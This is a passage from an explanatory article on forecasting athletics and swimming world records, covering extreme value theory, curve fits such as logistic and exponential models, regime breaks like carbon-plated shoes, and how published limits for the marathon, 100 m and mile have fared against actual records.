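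The two studies' results differ because they address different questions. Einmahl and He take the athletes in the data as given and use repeated races to help locate each athlete's personal endpoint. Leonelli treats the athletes as draws from a population, so the next champion may be better than any so far. Einmahl and He's theory covers that possibility only by assuming that, in a large enough sample, the best personal endpoint is practically the same as the end of the wider distribution. This assumption may be reasonable with 5,618 sprinters in the data, though a single exceptional athlete like Bolt could still invalidate it.

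### How good a record is

Einmahl and Magnus also measured how good each current record was, using *Q*, the expected number of athletes who would beat the record if a new field of the same size competed under the same distribution. Setting *x* to the record in the tail formula gives an estimate of *Q*. They reported exp(−*Q*), which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for better records.

A high-quality record can still be far from the limit. Gruisen estimated that Bolt's 200 m record of 19.19 seconds had a quality of 0.94, although the limit was about half a second faster, at 18.68. The 110 m hurdles record of 12.80 had a quality of only 0.16, although it was closer to its limit of 12.58. A new field of hurdlers would be expected to produce 1.8 men faster than the record, and a new field of 200 m runners 0.06. The 200 m has more room for improvement, but its tail is much thinner, so few runners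 get near the limit.

If records were the best of many draws from one distribution, these quality scores would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In Gruisen's list, 7 of the 26 events score above 0.9, when about two or three would be expected. Perhaps a few champions do not belong to the same distribution as the rest of the field. Doping is another explanation for some of the older records.

*Q* is more useful than the endpoint for forecasting when a record will fall, but it is expressed per field of athletes rather than per year. Gruisen's *Q* for the men's 100 m was 0.02, so it would take about fifty new fields of 1,217 sprinters to produce one expected improvement on 9.58 seconds. That might take five centuries if each field took a decade to appear, or one century if each took two years. The method does not estimate how fast new sprinters arrive or whether they are getting better.

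### Possible now, under present conditions

In the 2006 version of *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory*, Einmahl and Magnus describe their ultimate record as what is possible in principle now, given current knowledge, shoes, suits, equipment and drug laws. A new shoe or a change in the doping rules can therefore change this limit. The method doesn't estimate when the limit will be reached, because it uses no information about how performances change over time.

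Later descriptions of the limit are less precise. Einmahl and Smeets interpret their figure as the best time that anyone could run "in the near future". University of Amsterdam's *The ultimate 100 meter records* (2025), a press release about Einmahl and He's work, calls a time below 9.49 highly unlikely "anytime soon". The 95% bound is not enough to support these forecasts, because it accounts for sampling error in the tail but not for future equipment or how long present conditions will last.

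The data also only roughly reflect "present conditions." Einmahl and He pooled times from 1991 to 2023 as if conditions had stayed the same for 33 years. If tracks or shoes improved, the early times came from a slower distribution than the late ones, and the estimated limit reflects a mix of the two. Leonelli allows for a steady trend, estimated at 0.3 to 0.8 kg a year. Leonelli's data begin in 2017, partly because retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics had exposed 61 doping violations in weightlifting. Starting in 1998 instead raised the limits by 4 and 5 kg for men and by 14 and 9 kg for women. Other statisticians have added a shoe effect or a changepoint to extreme value models of running.

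### What the data must contain

The method needs many performers, because its precision depends on the number of results in the tail. Einmahl and He give the approximate standard error of the logarithm of the endpoint, which amounts to

σ√(1 − Δ) / (√*k* · (γ²/(*M*₁*V*) − γ))

where σ² = (1 − γ)²(1 − 3γ + 4γ²) / ((1 − 2γ)(1 − 3γ)(1 − 4γ)) and Δ is the share of the variance that they remove by allowing for differences between athletes. With the averages in the first row of the invented example, 5% of 25,244 times (*k* = 1,262) and Δ = 0.35, the 95% bound is 9.47 seconds, the same as their published bound for that tail. With only 50 results in the tail and Δ = 0, it would be about 9.07, half a second below the record. And if the 50 results came from five people, Leonelli's objection would make even that too precise.

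The results must also come from comparable conditions, or the tail will reflect differences in wind, equipment or rules as well as ability. Athletics federations ensure much of this comparability by fixing the distance, limiting the allowed wind and banning drugs, and few other contests have kept so many conditions constant for so long.

The data must also include strong results that fell short of a record. A list of times can stop at 10.30 seconds, because the method discards slower results anyway, but it must include every result better than the method's threshold. A record series such as the NanoGPT contest's doesn't meet this requirement, but logs that keep every run by an AI agent could.

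## Fitting a levelling-off curve to the record series

Extreme value theory leaves out dates, so forecasters who want a timetable usually plot the record series against the calendar, fit a curve and extend it. If the curve levels off, its final level is an estimate of the ultimate record, and the rest of the curve gives a predicted date for each mark before it. The estimated limit is much less certain than the timetable.

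### Straight lines

A straight line is the simplest choice, but it never levels off. In 1992 the physiologists Whipp and Ward fitted lines to the average speeds of men's and women's world records and predicted that the fastest women would overtake the fastest men in the marathon in 1998. Andrew Tatem and colleagues at Oxford later did the same with winning times in the Olympic 100 m. Their lines cross at the 2156 Games, with women winning in 8.079 seconds and men in 8.098 (Taipei Times, 2004). They said the crossing might come as early as 2064 or as late as 2788.

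The lines predict impossible times if they are extended far enough. For 2008, Tatem's team forecast a men's time between 9.586 and 9.874 seconds and a women's time between 10.34 and 10.80. If the lines run through the middle of those ranges, the men's time falls by 0.011 seconds a year and the women's by 0.017. Women would then finish the 100 m in zero seconds in about 2636, some 150 years before the latest date forecast for the lines to cross. *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?* makes the same objection to a linear model of the 100 m, which eventually predicts an instantaneous race.

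Rohrer (2024) points out in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap* that the two forecasts also contradict each other. Whipp and Ward assumed that speed rises in a straight line, and Tatem's team assumed that time falls in one. A steady fall in time requires an accelerating rise in speed, since cutting the 100 m from 10 seconds to 9 adds 1.11 metres per second, while cutting it from 9 to 8 adds 1.39. The women's marathon record stopped falling quickly in the 1980s, before either forecast was made. It had fallen rapidly until then as women gained more chances to compete. Rohrer puts the average gap between men's and women's records in Olympic running events at 10.2% in 1990 and 11.2% in 2024.

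### The logistic curve

Nevill and Whyte (2005), in *Are there limits to running world records?*, replaced the line with a logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. With a starting level above zero, such a curve has the form

speed in year *t* = *m* + (*L* − *m*) / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *m* is the curve's starting level, *L* is its limit, *k* sets how abruptly it climbs, and *t*₀ is the year of fastest progress. They fitted this curve to twentieth-century world records in middle- and long-distance running, and it matched the data significantly better than straight lines did. They attributed the fast middle part to professional sport and to advances in technology and science. They concluded that men's records were within 1–3% of their limits and that the women's 1,500 m record of 3:50.46 (6.51 metres per second) might already have reached its limit.

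A year later, Nevill and Whyte (2006), in *Female Running Performances Are Unlikely to Equal Men's*, gave limits for the longer events:

| Event | Men's limit | Speed (m/s) | Women's limit | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 m | 12:12 | 6.83 | 14:30 | 5.75 |
| 10,000 m | 26:11 | 6.37 | 29:28 | 5.66 |
| Marathon | 2:03:38 | 5.69 | 2:18:35 | 5.07 |
| 20 km walk | 1:11:22 | 4.67 | 1:21:00 | 4.12 |

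The fitted limit for the women's marathon was wrong when it was published. Paula Radcliffe had already run 2:15:25 in 2003, more than three minutes faster than that limit. An ordinary curve fit doesn't force the limit to lie beyond the best record, because the curve passes among the points and some records are better than the curve predicts.

The logistic curve is also symmetrical, which strongly affects the estimate of *L*. Progress is always fastest halfway between the starting level and the limit. If a marathon curve starts at 4.0 metres per second and climbs fastest at 4.85, the limit must be 5.7, or a time of about 2:03:23. The Gompertz curve, another S-shape, climbs fastest only 37% of the way up. With the same starting level and the same point of fastest progress, its limit is 6.31 metres per second, or about 1:51:26. Both curves bend, so fitting the records better than a straight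 line is not evidence for one over the other.

Nevill and Whyte also applied the logistic curve to front-crawl swimming records since 1957, and in 2007 they reported that those speeds were levelling off too. Nevill was a professor at the University of Wolverhampton, whose press release about this work, *Beijing Olympics*, said that swimmers were unlikely to break world records at the 2008 Games. The forecast proved wrong within months.

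### The limiting exponential

Many forecasters leave out the slow start and model only the slowing down:

record in year *t* = *L* + *a* · exp(−*bt*)

The record begins at a distance *a* from the limit *L*, and each year it closes the same fraction, 1 − exp(−*b*), of the remaining gap. Forecaster A in the invented contest applied the same rule per record instead of per year.

*A statistical timetable for the sub-2-hour marathon* (Angus, 2019) fits a limiting exponential to all official marathon records since 1950. It is unusual in treating the date of a sub-two-hour run and its probability as a single question. On average, the men's curve came within about 1%, or 70 seconds, of the actual records. According to Runner's World's *When Will We See a Sub-2 Marathon, Really?*, the men's record fell by 30 seconds every 11 months in the 1950s, while the same improvement took six years in the 2010s.

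Angus used prediction intervals to get odds from the curve. In The Conversation, he explained them using the cricketer Don Bradman, who averaged 99.94 runs over 80 innings. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty in an average, which for Bradman runs from 71.0 to 128.8. A prediction interval describes a single future innings, and for Bradman it runs from 0 to 343.5. A record is a single performance, so the prediction interval applies. On any given date, the curve has a central value with a spread around it, and Angus looked for the date on which a chosen share of that spread lay below two hours. Monash University's *Stopwatch set for milestone marathon in 2032* gives the resulting dates. The last column is a reconstruction, explained below.

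| Chance of a sub-two-hour run | Date | Approximate central value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | June 2009 | 2:03:50 |
| 1% | January 2013 | 2:03:30 |
| 2% | April 2017 | 2:03:05 |
| 5% | June 2024 | 2:02:30 |
| 10% | May 2032 | 2:01:55 |
| 25% | March 2054 | 2:01:00 |

Angus's limit of 1:58:05 is the time that he gives a 10% chance of anyone ever beating. Outside's *How Likely Is a Sub-Two Hour Marathon in 2020?* puts the chance of anyone ever breaking two hours at about one in two, so the central curve must level off at about 2:00:00. These two times are 115 seconds apart, which is 1.28 standard deviations if the errors are normal, so one standard deviation is about 90 seconds. Each chance in the table can then be converted to a distance between the central curve and two hours. Those distances shrink by about 3% a year, which is the *b* of the fitted curve.

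When Angus published, Eliud Kipchoge's record stood at 2:01:39, but the reconstructed curve's central value did not reach that time until the mid-2030s. The central forecast for 2032 was therefore impossible, because it was slower than the existing record. A forecaster who started from Kipchoge's time and estimated how much further the record might fall would have given a higher probability to an early sub-two-hour run.

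The "10% by May 2032" figure is also easy to misread. Monash University announced that a man would "likely" break two hours in that month, though the model's probability was 10%. That figure comes from a prediction interval, so it is the chance that a single new record set on that date would be under two hours, not the chance that someone would have done it by then. Men had broken the marathon record seven times in the 16 years before the paper. If they had set seven more records by 2032, each with an independent chance of about 6% of being under two hours, the chance of at least one sub-two-hour run would have been about 35%. Real records are not independent, because an exceptional runner can set several, so the figure under the model lies between 10% and 35%. Since Sawe's run in London, Angus has suggested that 1:54 could be the new benchmark, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's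 *Lowering the marathon mark*.

Several reports noted that 1:58:05 is close to 1:57:58, the fastest possible time that the physiologist Michael Joyner estimated in 1991 from the limits of the human body. The match depends on the choice of 10%, which has no physiological basis. At 25% the same curve gives a limit of about 1:59:00, and at 1% about 1:56:30.

For women the 10% limit was 2:05:31, about ten minutes faster than Radcliffe's record. Angus calculated that the women's equivalent of a two-hour marathon for men was 2:07:33, which he rounded to 2:10:00. According to the model, women already had a 10% chance of running 2:10:00 in January 1996, when no woman had come within eleven minutes of it. Angus attributed the gap to untapped talent, particularly among East African women. *Outside* offers a better explanation for most of it. The women's series starts with Merry Lepper's 3:37:07 in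 1963 and drops to 2:38 by 1975, because organisers had mostly barred women from marathons until the 1970s. Fitting a curve to that drop treats the effect of letting women enter as athletic progress.

### Successive periods

One way to handle such changes is to fit a new curve after each one. In *The Citius End*, Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008) fitted successive exponential curves to each of 147 Olympic events, using 3,263 world records from 1896 to 2007. Their algorithm fits an exponential to the first three records of an event, then adds the next record and fits again. It starts a new period where the share of variation explained by the fit peaks and begins to fall. Each period must last at least six years and contain at least three records. This produced 363 periods with an average length of about 26 years, and most events had two or three.

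World records began at 75% of their estimated limits in 1896 and reached 99% by 2007. For the 125 events with usable data, Berthelot and colleagues then used the last period of each event to forecast when its record would reach 99.95% of its limit, which leaves a margin of about 0.005 seconds in the 100 m and four seconds in the marathon. About 13% of events had reached that level by 2007, and they forecast that half would reach it by 2027 and 90% by 2068. They concluded that people would reach their physiological limits within a generation.

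Part of this conclusion comes from the formula. Within each period, they fitted

record = *b* + Δ · exp(−*at*′)

where *t*′ runs from 0 to 1 over the period. They estimated *a* and the limit *b*, but set Δ equal to the improvement that athletes had already made in the period. Take an event in which the record fell from 100 to 90 seconds, so that Δ is 10, and let *a* be 3, their average value. A curve that starts at 100 has a limit of 90, which is the current record. A curve that ends at 90 has a limit of 89.5. Either way, the estimated limit hardly differs from the record that already stands, whatever athletes might do next. Angus's version, which estimates the starting gap freely, could have put the limit far below 90.

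The forecast also had a large margin of error. It estimated when marathon runners would come within four seconds of the estimated limit, but the average interval for these limits was plus or minus 2.28%, or nearly three minutes in a marathon. The interval for the median date therefore ran from 2002 to 2120, starting before the data ended.

Berthelot and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast also holds only under "present conditions", meaning that no new period begins. But in their data most events had already started at least one new period, and twenty years is most of an average period's length. Other evidence for a slowdown does not depend on the fitted limits. The number of new records per event each year fell from 0.72 to 0.17 after 1971, and the average improvement shrank from 2.4% in the first thirty years to 1.0% in the last ten. However, neither trend shows in what year records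 will stop.

### Experience instead of years

A record may depend less on the date than on how much people have practised the event. Engineers have long used experience curves for manufacturing costs, which tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. In its basic form the curve is

result = *c* · *X*^(−*q*)

where *X* is accumulated experience, *c* is the result when *X* is 1, and the learning rate, the improvement per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*q*). A learning rate of 6% corresponds to a *q* of 0.089. This basic form has no limit above zero, like Forecaster B's rule, but each further improvement takes twice as much additional experience as the one before.

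Weiss, Newman and colleagues (2016), in *One hundred and fifty years of sprint and distance running*, fitted an experience curve and an exponential to each season's best performances in eight Olympic running events. Season bests provide data every year, even when no record is set. The experience curves had learning rates of 3% for women and 6% for men. In the exponential fits, the remaining gap to the limit closed by 4% a year for women and 2% for men, with wide margins of error (plus or minus 2% for men). Half of the gap closes in 17 years at 4% a year and in 34 years at 2%. At 0%, the low end of the men's range, the record never approaches a limit.

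Weiss and colleagues made correspondingly cautious forecasts. They expected women to keep running 10–20% slower than men, and thought several middle- and long-distance records might fall within two or three decades. A 100 m time of 9.50 seconds might not come until the end of the century. They called the evidence inconclusive on whether anyone would run a marathon in under two hours before 2100.

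### Three readings and a limit

The uncertainty about limits has a simple mathematical source. A limiting exponential has three unknowns, so three readings of the record, taken at equal intervals, determine it completely. Call them *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃. Because the gap to the limit shrinks by the same factor in each interval,

(*y*₂ − *L*) / (*y*₁ − *L*) = (*y*₃ − *L*) / (*y*₂ − *L*)

Multiplying out cancels the *L*² terms and leaves

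*L* = (*y*₁*y*₃ − *y*₂²) / (*y*₁ + *y*₃ − 2*y*₂)

We can treat the invented contest's times of 100, 96 and 92.8 seconds as readings ten years apart. The numerator is 9,280 − 9,216 = 64 and the denominator is 0.8, so the limit is 80 seconds, the same as Forecaster A's. Only the third reading changes in the next table.

| Third reading | Second drop | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 93.2 s | 2.8 s | 86.7 s |
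| 93.0 s | 3.0 s | 84.0 s |
| 92.8 s | 3.2 s | 80.0 s |
| 92.6 s | 3.4 s | 73.3 s |
| 92.4 s | 3.6 s | 60.0 s |
| 92.2 s | 3.8 s | 20.0 s |
| 92.0 s | 4.0 s | none |

Changing one reading by 0.2 seconds, about 0.2 percent, moves the limit by between about 3 and 40 seconds. When the second drop equals the first, the denominator is zero and there is no limit. When the second drop is larger, the formula returns a meaningless number. For example, a third reading of 91.9 seconds gives a limit of 260 seconds, slower than every record in the series.

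If *r* is the second drop divided by the first, a small error in the third reading shifts the estimated limit by 1/(1 − *r*)² times that error. The multiplier is 4 when *r* is 0.5, 25 when it is 0.8 and 100 when it is 0.9, so the estimate is least stable when a series is slowing only gently. Spacing the readings further apart lowers the multiplier, because more of the gap to the limit closes between them. If the gap closes at Angus's 3% a year, the multiplier is about 15 for readings ten years apart and about 3 for readings thirty years apart. But three readings thirty years apart span sixty years, and the rules, the equipment and the pool of athletes would have to stay comparable throughout.

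The men's marathon shows both difficulties. Runners set world records in Berlin in September 1998, 2008 and 2018, with times of 2:06:05, 2:03:59 and 2:01:39. The record fell by 126 seconds in the first decade and 140 in the second, so a curve through these times does not level off. By contrast, the record stood at 2:15:17 at the end of 1958, 2:06:50 at the end of 1988 and 2:01:39 at the end of 2018, and a curve through these times levels off at 1:53:26. Without Kipchoge's 2018 run in Berlin, the last time would have been 78 seconds slower and the limit would have been 1:59:39, more than six minutes higher.

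Fitting a curve to dozens of records reduces this effect but does not remove it. *Countdown To The First Sub-2:00:00* (Ortlund, Hudson and Martin, 2012) fitted the same exponential to three versions of men's marathon history from the mid-1920s to 2011. Two were lists of the fastest time each year, which differ mainly in a few races before the Second World War whose courses may have been short. The third was the world-record series.

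| Data | Share of variation explained | First sub-two-hour run | Record in 2028 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly bests, first list | 92% | 2029 | 2:00:06 | 1:50:54 |
| Yearly bests, second list | 93% | 2032 | 2:00:33 | 1:52:56 |
| World records | 95% | 2035 | 2:00:50 | 1:54:15 |

Disputes about a few old races thus moved the limit by two minutes. All three curves fit well, and the world-record series fits best partly because a record can never get worse. Ortlund and colleagues preferred the yearly lists for forecasting, since a record series has no new point in most years. The three curves give forecasts for 2028 within 44 seconds of one another, but their limits are more than three minutes apart. Angus's central curve, fitted to records from 1950 to 2018 with the same formula, levels off at about 2:00:00, almost six minutes above the highest of the three limits. Ortlund and colleagues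 also collected earlier estimates of the limit from other researchers, which range from 1:37:30 to 2:03:38.

Shorter series constrain the limit even less. *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games* fits a levelling-off curve to Olympic winning times in the 100 m, with 26 Games for men and 19 for women. The men's data clearly favoured one limit. The women's data were also compatible with a limit that the researchers considered unrealistic, and they expected that only results from further Olympics would rule it out.

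## How the athletics forecasts turned out

Forecasters have predicted records fairly well over the next few years but have been poor at predicting where progress will end. Men have run faster than several estimated limits for the marathon, in one case only two years after the estimate. Nobody has beaten a published limit for the men's 100 m, but the record has stood since 2009, so those limits remain untested.

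The table compares 14 forecasts with the records as of early December 2026. It includes forecasts from two papers not discussed earlier. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (Arderiu and de Fondeville, 2021) used the fastest road races of 2001–2019 to forecast when someone would first run an official marathon in under two hours. *2024* (Patoz, Finiel and Borrani, 2024) forecast which front-crawl records would be broken in 2024. The two forecasts for the mile come from Outside's *Relax, We're Nowhere Near the End of World Records*, a history of failed predictions.

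| Event and forecaster | Made | Forecast | Record now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's 100 m, Einmahl and Magnus | 2006 | limit 9.29 s | 9.58 s (2009) | untested |
| Men's 100 m, Einmahl and He | 2025 | limit 9.56 s | 9.58 s (2009) | untested |
| Women's 100 m, Einmahl and He | 2025 | limit 10.34 s | 10.49 s (1988) | untested |
| Men's marathon, Einmahl and Magnus | 2006 | limit 2:04:06 | 1:59:30 (2026) | passed in 2008 |
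| Men's marathon, Nevill and Whyte's later paper | 2006 | limit 2:03:38 | 1:59:30 (2026) | passed in 2013 |
| Men's marathon, Ortlund and colleagues | 2012 | under two hours in 2029–2035 | 1:59:30 (2026) | three to nine years late |
| Men's marathon, Angus | 2019 | 10% chance of under two hours in May 2032 | 1:59:30 (2026) | happened six years earlier |
| Men's marathon, Arderiu and de Fondeville | 2021 | even chance of under two hours before 2028 | 1:59:30 (2026) | about right |
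| Women's marathon, Einmahl and Magnus | 2006 | limit 2:06:35 | 2:09:56 (2024) | untested |
| Women's marathon, Arderiu and de Fondeville | 2021 | limit 2:12:55 in 2025 | 2:09:56 (2024) | passed in 2023 |
| Men's mile, Arthur Kennelly | 1906 | limit 3:58.1 | 3:43.13 (1999) | passed in 1954 |
| Men's mile, Scientific American | 1976 | 3:30 by 2028 | 3:43.13 (1999) | 13 seconds short |
| Women's 100 m freestyle, Radicchi | 2012 | limit 51.87 s | 51.71 s (2017) | passed in 2017 |
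| Freestyle, Patoz and colleagues | 2024 | new records in six events in 2024 | varies | one of the six fell that year |

No one broke either marathon record in the big autumn races of 2026. Tigst Assefa came closest, running 2:11:04 in Berlin, according to World Athletics' *Assefa holds on for 2:11:04 as Adola regains Berlin crown* (2026). The men's and women's winners in Chicago ran 2:01:09 and 2:13:33, according to World Athletics' *Feysa and Kipruto triumph in swift Chicago races* (2026).

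### The men's marathon

In 2006 Tilburg University announced that male marathon runners could improve the world record, then Paul Tergat's 2:04:55, by at most 49 seconds. Haile Gebrselassie took 56 seconds off it in two Berlin races, in 2007 and 2008, passing the estimated limit in the year that Einmahl and Magnus's paper appeared in a journal. The record is now 5 minutes 25 seconds faster than Tergat's, an improvement more than six times the estimated maximum. Einmahl and Magnus had limited their claim to "today's state of the art", which would excuse them for not foreseeing new equipment, but Gebrselassie passed their limit nine years before the first carbon-plated racing shoes went on sale.

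The men's marathon limit of 2:03:38 from Nevill and Whyte's 2006 paper lasted a little longer. Patrick Makau matched it to the second in 2011, and Wilson Kipsang ran 15 seconds faster in 2013. Joshua Cheptegei matched their men's 10,000 m limit of 26:11 in 2020.

Forecasts of dates were also wrong, though by less. Ortlund and colleagues report that in 1998 Liu and Schutz forecast a best marathon time of 2:06:07 in 2010 and 2:02:39 in 2050. The fastest man of 2010 ran 2:04:48, and Eliud Kipchoge beat the 2050 forecast in 2018. Ortlund and colleagues' own smooth curves reached 2:02:39 between 2012 and 2014, four to six years too early, and two hours between 2029 and 2035, which was too late.

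Marathon results in the two seasons before London did not suggest that anyone was about to break two hours. Sabastian Sawe had run the fastest marathons of 2024 and 2025, in 2:02:05 and 2:02:16, and both were at least 90 seconds slower than Kelvin Kiptum's record. In London on 26 April 2026, he finished in 1:59:30, running the first half in 1:00:29 and the second in 59:01. NBC Sports (2026) also lists Amos Kipruto's time from the same race, 2:01:39, which equals the world record that stood until 2022.

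Simon Angus has refitted his limiting exponential after each new record, and his limit has moved from 1:58:05 in 2019 to 1:55:40 in 2023 and 1:54:00 in 2026. The first change is larger than these figures suggest, because the 2019 limit was for a 10% chance, while the 2023 limit, published in The Conversation (2023), is for a 25% chance and assumes that another runner like Kiptum would be at the start line. At 25%, the 2019 curve levelled off at about 1:59:00 and reached two hours in March 2054, while the 2023 curve reaches two hours in March 2027. Two records that together took 64 seconds off the marathon therefore moved the limit by more than three minutes and the date by 27 years.

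Angus attributed most of the change in the forecast to Kiptum, because adding only Kipchoge's 2022 record moved the date by "just a few months", from May 2032 to November 2031. But the May 2032 date is for a 10% chance and the November 2031 date is for a 25% chance. When both dates are for a 25% chance, Kipchoge's 30-second improvement accounts for 22 years of the 27-year change.

According to Angus's article in Monash Lens, *Kenya's Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*, the 2023 version gave a one in 4.29 chance of a run under two hours on the day of Sawe's race, and a one in 7.4 chance of a run as fast as 1:59:30. The 2019 version gave about a 6% chance of a run under two hours on that date, so refitting to two more records roughly quadrupled the chance. Angus called Sawe "just a touch early" compared with March 2027, but that is only the date when the chance reaches 25%, and it was already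 23% on the day of the race. With a 20% threshold, the date would have been around 2024. The chance on a given day is therefore more informative than the forecast date, though a single race cannot show whether one in four was right.

### Sprints, the mile and the javelin

Estimates of the fastest possible men's 100 m time have moved towards the record, while the marathon record is now faster than the estimated limits. Successive extreme value estimates for the 100 m went from 9.29 seconds to 9.51 and then 9.56, against Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Much of this convergence comes from larger samples that include Bolt's own races, so it does not count as a successful forecast. The forecast that the 100 m record would stand has been correct every year since 2009.

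A long-standing record is weak evidence of a limit. Emmanuel Wanyonyi broke the men's 1,000 m record by 0.13 seconds in July 2026, almost 27 years after Noah Ngeny set it, according to World Athletics. Runners lowered the men's mile record steadily until 1999, but the 2000s were, according to Outside, the first decade without a new one since modern record-keeping began. Forecasters have been wrong about the mile in both directions. In 1906 Arthur Kennelly, a Harvard engineer, calculated that someone would eventually run 3:58.1, and John Landy ran 3:58.0 in 1954. The 1976 forecast of a 3:30 mile by 2028 extrapolated from the rapid progress of its day and will almost certainly be wrong.

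Forecasters have also misjudged how hard a particular record is to beat. In its 2006 announcement, Tilburg University described two javelin records as apparently unbeatable on paper, Jan Železný's 98.48 metres and Osleidys Menéndez's 71.70 metres. Železný's record still stands, but Barbora Špotáková broke Menéndez's in 2008. The junior Yan Ziyi also beat Menéndez's mark in May 2026 with a throw of 71.74 metres, which World Athletics ratified as an under-20 record.

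### Regime breaks

Many of these failures involve a regime break, a change in equipment, rules or participants that shifts results away from the earlier trend. Models fitted to older results cannot predict these breaks, and they can make a temporary slowdown look like the approach to a limit. *Speed Trends in Male Distance Running*, published in 2014, reported that the number of fast times run each year in the 5,000 m, 10,000 m and marathon had levelled off, and that the two track records had gone unbroken for longer than at any time since the 1940s. Three years later Nike released the Vaporfly, a shoe with a curved carbon-fibre plate in light, springy foam.

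Arderiu and de Fondeville review the research on these shoes. In laboratory tests, runners wearing them used about 4% less energy at the same speed, which in theory makes a runner 2–3% faster. A comparison of elite marathon times with and without the shoes found a gain of 1–3%. Even 1% of a two-hour marathon is 72 seconds, more than Sawe took off the record. In January 2020 World Athletics limited soles to 40 mm and shoes to one plate but left the basic technology legal, so the shift in results has lasted.

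Swimming had a break in its trend that later partly reversed. Full-body suits arrived in the late 1990s and led to a surge of records in 2008 and 2009, before the sport's governing body banned them. Nevill forecast that swimmers were unlikely to break world records at the 2008 Beijing Games, shortly before they set 25 there. Some suit-era records stayed out of reach for several years after the ban, so a curve fitted across the whole period described neither set of conditions. One remedy is to discard the earlier results. *Prediction and Analysis of Tokyo Olympic Games Swimming Results* includes a forecast based only on the London and Rio Games, the two held between the ban and Tokyo. A straight line can always be drawn exactly through two points, so such a fit gives no estimate of its error.

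Pacing particularly affects marathon times. Kipchoge ran 1:59:40 in Vienna in 2019 behind rotating pacemakers who sheltered him from the wind, two minutes faster than his official record at the time. Women who race alongside men can follow male runners in the same way, and World Athletics keeps a separate record for women-only races. That record is Assefa's 2:15:41 from London in April 2026, 5 minutes 45 seconds slower than the overall women's record. Pacing explains only part of the gap, since courses and fields differ too. Arderiu and de Fondeville did not distinguish between the two kinds of race because separating them would have left too little data.

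Wider participation is harder to date because it happens over decades. The science journalist David Epstein argued that Bolt would never have become a sprinter in another country, and that others like him must have gone undiscovered. Older equipment also makes past athletes look worse than they were. For a television documentary, the Canadian Olympic sprinter Andre De Grasse ran 100 m in 11.0 seconds in leather shoes on a dirt track like the ones on which Jesse Owens ran 10.2. Outside magazine cites both examples and argues that forecasters should not exclude such changes, since past progress depended on them and future progress will too.

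Doping can improve results, and better testing can worsen them. In 1993 Chinese women ran far faster than any woman had before, most famously Wang Junxia in the 3,000 m. The statistician Richard Smith later estimated that, if someone broke the 3,000 m record that year, the chance of a time as fast as Wang's was 0.00047.

### Adding the shoes to the model

Statisticians can include a break by giving it a term of its own. Arderiu and de Fondeville collected the 100 fastest runners of each year from 2001 to 2019 in the marathon, half marathon and 10 km, for men and women, and kept the 200 fastest times in each event. They modelled how many times beat a threshold each year and by how much, using the tail formula of extreme value theory. The centre of the distribution depends on the year *y*:

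centre in year *y* = μ₀ + β*y* + γ*S*(*y*)

β is the steady yearly trend. *S*(*y*) is 0 up to 2017 and 1 from 2018, by which time most elite runners had adopted the shoes, so γ is the size of the one-off shift. The scale of the tail also changes steadily with time. The model gives a separate limit for each year, which for the men's marathon was 1:59:43 in 2019 and 1:58:13 in 2025.

The shoe effect was significant in every event except the men's half marathon, and in the marathon it was 200% stronger for women than for men. The model converts a time into the time that would have been equally rare without the shoes. Kalkidan Gezahegne's 10 km record of 29:38 from 2021 becomes 29:44, one second slower than the record Joyciline Jepkosgei had set in 2017.

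The forecast for the men's marathon was good. Arderiu and de Fondeville put the chance of an official run under two hours at 0.1% in 2020 and below 10% in every year before 2025. The cumulative chance reached about 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2028, and the expected date was 2027. Sawe ran under two hours in April 2026, a year before the expected date. Arderiu and de Fondeville also expected someone to break the 2019 record within about two years, and Kipchoge did so in 2022.

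The women's marathon forecast was bad. The model gave a 1% chance of a new record in 2021, an expected wait of 15 years, and a limit of 2:12:55 for 2025. Assefa ran 2:11:53 in 2023, and Ruth Chepngetich ran 2:09:56 a year later, almost three minutes below that limit. In the men's half marathon, Yomif Kejelcha's 56:51 in August 2026 (World Athletics, *Kejelcha regains world half marathon record with 56:51 in Buenos Aires*, 2026) also beat the model's limit for 2025 by 17 seconds, though it awaits ratification.

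Adding the break improved these forecasts only slightly. For the men's marathon, it raised the chance of a run under two hours in 2030 from about 40% to just over 50%, but made no significant difference before 2025. For the women's marathon, it cut the expected wait from 21 years to 15, when the true wait was about four. The success of the men's forecast therefore came mostly from the yearly trend and from using 200 results instead of a few dozen records. The shoe term was based on only two seasons, 2018 and 2019. It assumed a single step, so it could not represent shoes that kept improving or runners who learned to train in them.

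### A changepoint in the women's marathon

Chepngetich improved the women's record by almost two minutes and her own best by nearly five, which led some commentators to suspect doping. In *Is Ruth Chepngetich's Marathon World Record Valid?*, Mabe and Smith (2025) asked how surprising the run was, given earlier races on the same course. Richard Smith was also the statistician who had assessed Wang's record. Mabe and Smith took the ten fastest women at each Chicago Marathon from 1998 to 2023 and fitted three versions of an extreme value model, with no trend, with a steady trend, and with a trend whose slope changes in a given year, called the changepoint. They first set the changepoint at 2016, the last year before the new shoes.

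| | Steady trend | Changepoint in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit for 2024 | 2:12:33 | 2:07:15 |
| Chance that the limit was under 2:10 | 3.4% | 98% |
| Chance of a winning time under 2:10 in 2024 | 1.1% | 25% |

The changepoint model fits the earlier races much better (*p* = 0.00006). Its estimated improvement after 2016 is about 1.6 minutes a year, compared with 0.2 for the steady trend. But its range of plausible limits extends almost to the men's world record, which few runners would believe. The result also depends heavily on the year chosen for the changepoint. A changepoint in 2010 fits better still and cuts the chance of a winning time under 2:10 from 25% to about 6%. In their slides on the analysis, Mabe and Smith concluded that "it's not all due to the shoes". The paper suggests larger prizes and the move away from women-only races as other causes.

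On this evidence they saw no reason to suspect doping from the time alone. The figure for Chepngetich was 0.347, compared with 0.00047 for Wang. Chepngetich later failed a test on a sample from March 2025, five months after the race, and received a three-year ban. Her record still stands (Price, 2026). The failed test does not show that she was doping in Chicago, but it does show a weakness in the method, because a break in the trend makes fast times look normal whatever caused the break.

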